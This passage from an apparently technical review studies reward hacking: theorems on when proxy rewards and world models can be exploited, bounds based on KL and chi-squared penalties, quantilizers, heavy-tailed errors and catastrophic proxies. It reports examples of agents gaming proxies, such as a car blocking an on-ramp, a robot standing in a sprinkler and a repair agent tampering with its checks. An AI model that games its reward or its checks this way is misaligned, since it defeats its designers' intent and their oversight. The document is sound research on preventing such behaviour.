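| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

Leaving out the kitchen is safe in the first row because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy still counts.

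Both safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. In the first row, switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.6 but lowers the intended return from 1 to 0.6. In the third row, switching from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom on one day in five raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the intended return from 2 to 1.3.

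### Why agreement has to be complete

Consider a single choice between three actions, with these returns for always choosing each one:

| Policy | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 1.5 |
| 55% S and 45% P | 1.1 | 0.825 |

Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. But moving from Q to the mixture raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.1 and lowers the intended return from 1 to 0.825. Any mixture of S and P that gives S a weight between one half and two thirds has the same effect. These reversals would all disappear only if S had an intended return of 2, which would make the two returns equal for every policy.

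Skalse and colleagues' theorem on open sets extends this to any two non-trivial rewards with different rankings. One version of the proof takes four steps and uses the fact that return is linear in visit counts.

1. Treat the visit counts and the reward as vectors, so that $J_R(\pi)=F^\pi\cdot R$. Visit counts cannot vary freely, since they have a fixed sum and have to fit the way the environment moves between states. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions they can vary in $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent directions, which is also the number of free probabilities in a policy. Let $r$ and $\tilde r$ be the parts of the intended and proxy rewards that lie in these directions. If neither reward is trivial, neither vector is zero.
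2. If the policy set contains an open set (a policy and every small enough change to it), the corresponding visit counts contain a small ball, so they can move slightly in any of the permitted directions. This holds because policies and visit counts have the same number of dimensions, and because visit counts determine the policy: $\pi(a\mid s)=F(s,a)/\sum_{a'}F(s,a')$ wherever the policy visits every state.
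3. Move the visit counts a little in the direction $v=\tilde r/|\tilde r|-r/|r|$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two reward vectors, the proxy return changes at the rate $|\tilde r|(1-\cos\theta)$ and the intended return at the rate $-|r|(1-\cos\theta)$. Unless $\theta$ is zero, the first rises and the second falls, and the pair is hackable.
4. If $\theta$ is zero, then $\tilde r=c\,r$ for some positive $c$. The proxy return is then $c$ times the intended return plus a constant, for every policy, and the two rewards are equivalent.

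For P, Q and S, the angle is only about 11 degrees. Moving along $v$ shifts probability away from Q, with 58% of it going to S and 42% to P. This split is within the range of harmful mixtures.

Step 2 handles a complication that does not appear in the three-action example. Training usually produces *stationary* policies, which use the same action probabilities every time they visit a state. Tossing a coin at the start to choose one of two policies, then following it throughout, is not stationary. In a hallway, a coin toss between "always left" and "always right" leads to one end or the other, whereas averaging their action probabilities produces a random walk. The formula in step 2 gives a stationary policy with the same visit counts as the coin toss.

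Two different reward functions can rank policies identically. A designer can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, for instance to encourage progress towards a goal. Over a whole run, these bonuses cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an unhackable proxy as the true reward up to scaling. This holds for returns, apart from a constant, but the reward functions themselves can differ by more than a scale factor.

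Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to ignore bad policies on the grounds that a competent learner would not end up with them. The set of all policies within some positive distance of the best return still contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. In the example, choosing S 90% of the time and Q otherwise has returns of 1.90 and 1.45, while choosing S 96% of the time and P otherwise has returns of 1.92 and 1.44. Both policies are within 0.1 of the best proxy return, and the two returns still rank them in opposite orders, although the loss is now only 0.01.

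### Finite sets of policies

A policy is *deterministic* if it always takes the same action in a given state. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so, as noted earlier, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists unless all their visit counts lie on one line.

The proof gradually changes the intended reward into its negative, which reverses every strict comparison between policies. Because the returns change continuously, each strictly ranked pair must tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie is unhackable, because no pair has reversed yet, and it is not equivalent to the intended reward, because it has a new tie. In the example, the designer could keep P at 0 and Q at 1 and lower the value of S. The ranking is still correct when S is 1.5, but Q and S have changed places when S is 0.5. They tie when S is exactly 1, which gives the required proxy.

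Skalse and colleagues originally required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows why this is not enough. For example, a program-repair agent might have three policies, which work on all, half or none of its steps and wait on the rest. Their visit counts lie on a line, so their order depends only on whether repairing is worth more than waiting. Any other reward gives the same order, the opposite order or a tie among all three. The proof fails here because all the ties occur at once, which makes the reward trivial. The correction is small and leaves the rest of the proof intact.

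The theorem is less useful to a designer than it seems. An unhackable proxy can rank policies differently from the true reward only if at least one of the two rewards gives some policies exactly the same return. Such ties rarely occur when the rewards come from measurements.

Finite sets of policies also tolerate small errors in the proxy. If every policy's proxy return is within $e$ of its intended return, and any two intended returns differ by more than $2e$, the rankings are the same. But the gaps between intended returns shrink quickly as the environment grows. Twenty states with two actions each allow about a million deterministic policies. If their intended returns lie between 0 and 10, the average gap between neighbouring returns is at most 0.00001.

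### Proxies that only leave out distinctions

A designer might want a proxy that is coarser than the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues call $R_2$ a *simplification* of $R_1$ if $R_2$ keeps every tie in $R_1$, reverses no strict comparison and turns at least one strict comparison into a tie. For the cleaning robot, counting rooms is a simplification of the values 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable but is not a simplification of the values 1, 1, 1, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen and the intended reward values them equally.

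Simplifications can fail to exist because a designer cannot set the returns of different policies independently. One of their examples has two states, and at each step the agent chooses which state to enter next. It starts in either state with equal probability, and $\gamma=0.5$. There are four deterministic policies: always go to state 0, always go to state 1, stay, or alternate. Working out the visit counts gives

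$$J(\text{alternate})=2J(\text{always 0})+2J(\text{always 1})-3J(\text{stay}).$$

Suppose the intended returns are 0 for "always 0", 1 for "stay", 4 for "always 1" and therefore 5 for "alternate". The designer can tie the lowest two by making the returns 1, 1, 3 and 5, but cannot tie the middle two. If "stay" and "always 1" both have a return of 1 and "always 0" still has 0, the formula gives "alternate" a return of −1, which makes the best policy the worst.

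In general, a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when $D'\le D-2$, where $D$ is the number of independent directions in which the visit counts differ across the whole policy set, and $D'$ counts only the directions that separate policies with equal intended returns. Each independent tie in the intended reward restricts the designer further, and at least two degrees of freedom must remain because one only changes the scale of the reward. In the two-state example $D=2$, so an intended reward without ties has a non-trivial simplification, while one that already has a tie can be simplified only to the trivial reward.

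### When the model of the environment is wrong

An agent can also go wrong even when its reward is correct. Many systems learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then plan or train inside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two such models *exploitable* if some policy has a higher return than another under the first model and a lower return under the second. One of the two can be the real environment.

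The linear proof no longer works, because changing the model changes the visit counts. The 2026 paper instead uses the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. At each policy, it compares the gradients of the two returns, the directions in which they rise fastest. Wherever the gradients point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they point the same way throughout an open set, they must do so everywhere, because the returns are ratios of polynomials, and the two models then rank all policies alike. So on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial models are either equivalent or exploitable. The same proof covers wrong rewards, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

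The guarantee for finite sets of policies does not carry over from rewards to transition models. A reward can take any values, so a designer can always change it gradually into its negative. Transition probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which may leave too little room to change the ranking. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns a reward of 1 in both of two states, a second earns it in only one of them, and a third never earns it. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first has a return of 10 and the third a return of 0 under every model, while the second has a return between 0.5 and 9.5. The ranking is therefore the same under every model, so a wrong model is harmless here and no unexploitable pair with different rankings exists. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets do have such pairs.

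It does offer a weaker guarantee, which ignores small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, write $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective planning horizon, and let $d$ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured as total variation distance. The two models' returns for any one policy then differ by at most

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)d}.$$

The two models therefore cannot rank two policies in opposite orders if the gap between the policies' returns is larger than $B$ under both models. With $d=0.01$ and a horizon of 10 steps, $B$ is about 0.83, and the maximum return is 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, $B$ is about 50, and the maximum return is 100. By comparison, an error of 0.01 in the reward at each step could change the return over 100 steps by at most 1.

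The bound is tight. In the worst case, one action is safe, the other has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end with no further reward, and the model swaps the two. Over the longer horizon, the real return is 100 for the safe action and about 50 for the risky one, but the model predicts the reverse.

### Is one reversal too many?

Laidlaw and colleagues call unhackability "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. If the proxy and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, the proxy is hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the policies.

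The example with P, Q and S makes the objection look strong. The best policy for the proxy is S, which is also the best for the intended reward, so optimising this hackable proxy fully gives a perfect result. Ordinary training does no harm along the way either. Give each action an adjustable score, make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score (a "softmax"), and let the scores follow the gradient of the proxy return. The intended return then changes at the rate

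$$\sum_a \pi(a)^2\,\big(\tilde R(a)-J_{\tilde R}\big)\big(R^*(a)-J_{R^*}\big).$$

The terms for P and S are never negative. The term for Q is negative only when the proxy return is above 1 and the intended return is below 1, and then the term for P is at least six times as large, so the intended return never falls from any starting point.

Hackability also does not distinguish a slightly worse policy from a harmful one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing policies with a baseline, the return if nobody deploys the agent. If P stands for having no agent, the mixture of S and P is worse than Q but much better than the baseline. They add that a policy can fall below the baseline without being catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

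Skalse and colleagues think the main problem with this definition is its symmetry. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but nobody expects the robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt optimised nine hand-made proxies and found reward hacking in five, although the other four were almost certainly hackable too by this definition.

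Skalse and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance which policies an optimiser will pass through. They made no assumptions about its path because reinforcement learning with neural networks is poorly understood and often stops at a suboptimal policy. Improvements can also come suddenly. In one study they cite, better optimisation led a simulated running robot to adopt a cartwheeling motion that so far exceeded earlier performance that it broke the simulator.

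A small change to the example supports them. Suppose the rewards stay the same but the agent has only one adjustable number, which moves probability from Q to S and P in a fixed 55 to 45 ratio. Starting from Q, gradient ascent now raises the proxy return steadily to 1.1, where it stops, while the intended return falls to 0.825. Whether this hackable proxy does harm depends on how the adjustable numbers determine the probabilities of the actions, and nobody can work that out by inspecting a large neural network.

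Whether an optimiser finds an exploit also depends on how much it searches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the policies that a method can represent from those that a given optimiser will find. For example, one method draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If an exploit turns up once in 10,000 answers, 16 draws include it about 0.16% of the time and 10,000 draws about 63% of the time, even though the proxy is equally hackable in both cases.

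Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The quoted claim does not follow from their theorem, since they also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does imply that a proof of safety needs some further restriction, on the policies, the optimiser or the size of the losses that count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, a reference policy and the proxy's optimum, and rules out the case where the optimum is worse. This does not guarantee anything about a training run that stops early. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy and true rewards be correlated on the behaviour of a reference policy.

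It is also possible to study the path itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider language models trained on automatic checks that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $u$ be the share of answers that the check accepts and $w$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that the model is correct at the rate $u(1-w)$. In their idealised version of training, $u$ never falls. Correctness falls exactly when

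$$u\,\dot w>(1-w)\,\dot u,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. If the check accepts 50% of answers, 20% of those are wrong, and acceptance is rising by one percentage point per step, correctness falls once the wrong share rises by more than 1.6 points per step.

This is a much narrower test than hackability, but nobody can apply it using the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the record has the same distribution whether all accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, because the check produces the same results either way, so more data from the same check doesn't help. The proof assumes that developers have no other information about which answers are correct, but they can get some by having a person audit some of the accepted answers. In the paper's experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced the number of accepted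 errors and increased the number of correct answers.

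## Guarantees that hold near a trusted way of behaving

A useful guarantee is possible if the proxy only has to be reliable for behaviour close to a policy people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues call this trusted policy the reference policy. They define a reward function $\tilde R$ as an *$r$-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the intended reward $R^*$, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, is $r>0$. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower intended return than the reference policy.

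The first condition rules out reward functions that were never plausible proxies, such as the negative of the intended reward. The second condition allows mediocre results, unlike the strict ranking definition.

In one test environment, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a car trained only to maximize average speed stops permanently on the on-ramp. The cars behind it can't merge, so highway traffic keeps moving fast while the blocked cars' commutes grow without limit.

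Ordinary supervised learning can produce a correlated proxy. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the variance of $R^*$, its correlation with $R^*$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. This assumes the training labels reflect the intended reward.

### The lower bound

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Call the results $Z$ (intended) and $\tilde Z$ (proxy).
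2. Write $\tilde Z=rZ+e$. The remainder $e$ is uncorrelated with $Z$ and has variance $1-r^2$.
3. Under the reference policy $e$ averages zero, but a new policy $\pi$ can seek out steps where it is high. Let $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ be the occupancy measures of the new and reference policies. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\mathbb E_\pi[e]\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)^2/\mu_0(s,a)-1$ is the *chi-squared divergence* between them.
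4. Average the equation in step 2 over $\pi$ and rearrange:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[Z]\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The left side is the true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain is about 1.25 at a divergence of 4, zero at about 21, and about −0.20 at 25. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

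The program-repair agent from earlier shows the bound at work, with the same reference policy (70% repairing, 29% waiting, 1% tampering) and correlation (0.91).

| Policy | Divergence | Proxy return | Guaranteed intended return | Actual intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Always repair | 0.43 | 10 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 95% repair, 5% tamper | 0.54 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
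| Always tamper | 99 | 20 | −0.2 | 0 |

Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the bound, which means maximising the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and $\tilde\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. For the repair agent, the best policy by this criterion is approximately the one in the third row. It is much better than the reference policy, although it tampers five times as often.

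Sometimes the bound cannot rise above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a case for every correlation between 0 and 1. Maximising the bound still prevents hacking, because staying with the reference policy always gives a bound of zero.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the result. They consider every reward function that has the required correlation with the proxy and work out the worst one for a given policy. If the proxy gain is $g$ standard deviations, the true gain is at least

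$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

In the example above, this raises the guarantee at divergence 4 from 1.25 to 1.8 and leaves it at about −0.20 at divergence 25. The largest possible gain at divergence 4 is 2, and a policy can reach it only by shifting its behaviour exactly in proportion to the proxy, which leaves no room to exploit the error.

### What to penalise

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*, $\sum_x P(x)\ln\big(P(x)/Q(x)\big)$, where $P$ is the new model's distribution over answers and $Q$ is the starting model's. The method of Laidlaw and colleagues instead uses the chi-squared divergence, and it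 compares how often the policies visit each state, not just how they act there.

The first difference matters when small changes accumulate. Suppose an agent starts in a safe state, leaves it with probability 1% per step, can never return, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Raising the probability to 2% adds a KL divergence of only 0.004 per step in the safe state, but the discounted share of time the agent spends outside rises from 50% to 66%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that penalising changes in action probabilities cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

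The two penalties also treat rare actions differently. When a policy takes an action more often than the reference policy does, the KL penalty on that action grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. Under a KL penalty of any strength, the repair agent repairs on at most 87% of steps, because a penalty weak enough for it to stop waiting is also weak enough for it to tamper. With a weight of 0.2 on the KL term, the optimal policy tampers on 68% of steps.

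Laidlaw and colleagues tested both differences in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed, as described above.
- In pandemic control, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- In glucose monitoring, the agent gives insulin to simulated diabetics, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.
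- In the language-model test, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion serves as the intended reward.

The table gives the median intended reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on intended reward |
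|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, all five proxies led to hacking. In glucose monitoring, a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared, so most of the advantage came from comparing states. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states alone scored best, at −10.24. The language-model scores are close, but one of the five KL runs collapsed, and a separate judge model rated its answers above the reference policy's only 12% of the time.

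The right strength is hard to find. In traffic control, halving the chi-squared coefficient from 0.00002 to 0.00001 changed the median score from −1.35 to −54.35 thousand. Liu and colleagues object that the original experiments chose the coefficient using the intended reward, which a designer would not have. They chose theirs by worst-case return, but concede that there is no principled way to choose $r$.

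They also found that the original code under-trained the network that estimates how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does, so policies still visited states that the reference policy rarely or never reached. Training that network for longer was enough to improve worst-case returns. Their own method trains against the worst reward consistent with the correlation. As expected, it had the best worst-case returns, and it remained competitive on the intended reward. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features lost much of its advantage when the test reward included features absent from training.

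A reference policy can also help correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward. People compare runs of the policy trained on the current reward with runs of the reference policy, and the method fits the correction to their choices. If a person prefers a reference run to one in which the agent tampered, the method tends to lower the reward for tampering rather than raise it for everything in the preferred run. The reference policy need not be good, because it serves only as a contrast. The paper reports that, on benchmarks including the traffic and pandemic simulators, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

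### Quantilizers

The bounds so far concern average reward, which a rare catastrophe may barely change. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, proposed in 2016, limits rare harms directly. It ranks the actions of a base distribution by their proxy score and samples at random from the best fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected value of any non-negative cost rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. With $q=0.01$, a one-in-a-million risk becomes at most one in ten thousand. The bound holds for any proxy, even one that gives catastrophic actions high scores.

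The limit applies to each draw, so an agent that quantilizes separately at three successive steps can multiply a risk by $100^3$, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into a certainty. Drawing a whole plan at once avoids this, but the base distribution must then contain good plans.

Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation bound also applies to a quantilizer, because the quantilizer's chi-squared divergence from the base distribution is $1/q-1$. If proxy scores are normally distributed and their correlation with the true reward is 0.9, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.59 standard deviations at $q=20\%$, 0.50 at 10% and 0.18 at 5%, and it disappears just below 4%. These figures are worst cases, and if the two rewards are jointly normal, the actual gain at $q=1\%$ is about 2.4 standard deviations.

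### When a KL penalty fails

According to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), when the reward is either 0 or 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ makes no answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before training. With $\beta=0.2$, the limit is about 148 times.

No such cap exists for unbounded rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the intended value plus an error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t>0$. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. If the error is heavy-tailed and the intended value is light-tailed, such policies end up with no more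 intended value than the starting policy.

The proof moves a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose that 1% of the new policy's answers score above 1,000:

| Chance that a score exceeds $x$ | Gain in mean proxy score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | about 15 | 0.15 | about 100,000 |
| $e^{-x}$ (light tail) | about 10 | about 10 | astronomically large |

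Moving the threshold to 100,000 and the probability to 0.01% keeps both gains about the same. The KL divergence falls to 0.002 for the heavy tail but stays near 10 for the light one. The chi-squared divergence for the heavy tail rises to about 10 million, so a chi-squared penalty would still prevent the shift. That protection depends on finite variance. With a tail of $x^{-1.5}$, which has infinite variance, the chi-squared divergence of such a shift also goes to zero.

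If the error $X$ is light-tailed and independent of the intended value $V$, weakening the KL penalty raises the intended value without limit, provided that $V$ has no upper limit and an optimal policy exists at every $\beta$. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$, where $U=V+X$ is the proxy reward. This factor is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so the error doesn't affect how strongly the policy favours high $V$.

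Independence is a strong assumption, and replacing it with an unbiased error is not enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which $V$ has a standard normal distribution and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of $V$. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from average answers with large errors, so selecting for them cannot raise $V$ indefinitely. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, which doesn't affect the argument.)

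Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the samples looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing that would raise the reward enough to justify the added KL divergence. Using the best result 1% of the time would add 13 to the divergence and about 0.02 to the reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. They acknowledge that even with heavy tails, training might not find the policies in the theorem.

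### Overoptimisation curves

An earlier experiment had measured how the intended reward changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled the data for smaller proxy models. The gold score first rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and when the researchers simply kept the highest-scoring of several answers. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was

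$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy (here $\beta$ is not the penalty weight). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the whole gain disappears at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. The second distance is $e$ times the first, so the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times as large, whatever the constants. If the gold score peaks at a divergence of 10, it is back at its starting level at 74.

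Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from dependence between error and value, because light-tailed, independent errors would not produce it. They add that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

The same curve later fitted results from methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiment varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A designer therefore can't use these results to calculate how much preference data would move the peak to a given distance.

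### The price of staying close

The quality of a policy that stays close to its reference depends on the quality of the reference. If the reference policy is nearly optimal, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues ensures that any policy with a positive guaranteed gain is nearly optimal too. If the reference policy is poor, the improved policy may also be poor. In the pandemic simulator, even the best penalised policy closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on the intended reward. The bound also provides no guarantee for good actions that the reference policy never takes.

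Some developers have decided that the KL penalty's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without the penalty, with rewards from rule-based answer checks. The paper adds that a KL penalty only shrinks the set of policies available to the optimiser and leaves the proxy reward's errors in place, so it recommends correcting the reward instead.

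Another option is to move the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference with the current policy gave better results than weakening the penalty, whether from the start or gradually. But after each reset, the penalty measures distance from the new reference instead of the original. With a reward of 0 or 1 and $\beta=1$, one round of training to the optimum can make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely. After ten rounds with resets, the limit is about 22,000 times, so an exploit that began at one in a million answers can reach about 2%.

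## What happens when a slightly wrong objective is optimised hard

An optimiser can take the world far from any situation the designer considered if its policy is not constrained to stay close to trusted behaviour. Some theorems describe what happens when a fixed proxy is optimised, and others show that a disastrous proxy can pass a given test of alignment. They mostly leave open how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

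### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about. Human utility $U(s)$ increases with every attribute of the state $s$, and so does a cost function $C(s)$. A state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$ and no attribute is below its lower bound. A robot is given a proxy for human utility that increases with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. The robot changes the state gradually and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value.

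If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and raise its proxy score. The result holds for any optimisation method that fully maximises the proxy.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Both are at least zero, utility is $x+y$, and the resource limit is $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The best state has $x=y\approx 3.32$ and a utility of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$, so utility is 4.25. This lowers utility if the world started at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but raises it if the world started at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

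The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every $u$, the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and utility of at least $u$, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact (closed and bounded), so that going far enough in any direction makes a state either infeasible or worse than $u$. This condition holds exactly when every proxy that omits an attribute can push utility down to any level, given a low enough lower bound on an omitted attribute. If beauty could fall to −10 in Neth's example, the robot would give up ten more units of it to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would end at −5.68.

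Neth considers compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the original example satisfies it, yet a robot that starts at (2, 2) in that example leaves people better off, since beauty cannot fall below zero. The condition is also too strong, as it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. For example, squeezing $x+y$ into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve violates the condition, although this changes neither the ranking of states nor the robot's behaviour.

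Neth's alternative condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state that minimises this attribute is worse than the starting state. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In the example, it holds for every starting state with a utility above 4.25. It is easier to interpret than compactness, but it still covers only the final outcome, not how soon the decline begins.

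Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a designer can avoid the decline by changing the proxy during optimisation. They measure an attribute's *sensitivity*, the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on it. At $x=4$ and $y=2$, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so optimising a proxy that includes only beauty raises utility, as long as the robot wastes nothing. The designer has to replace the proxy once the two attributes are equal. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute's sensitivity, whereas designers use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters.

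### Optimising power and catastrophic value functions

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask which tests would keep out every disastrous proxy. Let $f(x)$ be the value that people assign to a state $x$, and $g(x)$ the value that the agent assigns to it. An *optimiser* takes a power $k\ge 0$, the function $g$ and a starting distribution $p$ that covers all states, and returns a new distribution $\Omega_k(g,p)$. It must satisfy four conditions:

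- At $k=0$ the distribution is still $p$.
- The expected value of $g$ never falls as $k$ grows.
- As $k$ goes to infinity, the probability that $g$ exceeds any level below its upper limit goes to one.
- The expected value of $g$ approaches that upper limit.

For bounded functions, the last two conditions are equivalent. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state by a factor proportional to $e^{kg(x)}$.

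The agent's function $g$ is *$\eta$-catastrophic* for $f$ if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser,

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\ \mathbb E_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)]\le\eta .$$

The threshold $\eta$ must be at least the worst value of $f$ and less than the best. If $\eta$ equals the worst value, $g$ is called simply *catastrophic*. This term is relative to the available states, so a proxy can be catastrophic even if the worst available state is only mildly bad.

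In the finite version, values lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect. The test allows $f$ and $g$ to differ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the $|X|$ states. If $f$ is not constant and no state is perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when $\beta\ge 1/|X|$, that is, when the test permits at least one disagreement. Copying $f$ and changing the value of the worst state to 1 produces such a proxy.

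Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and an agent controls two switches. A train slows down if it turns, and the trains crash if both turn.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with four equally likely states, expected human value falls from 0.50 to 0.26 at $k=10$ and to 0.006 at $k=50$.

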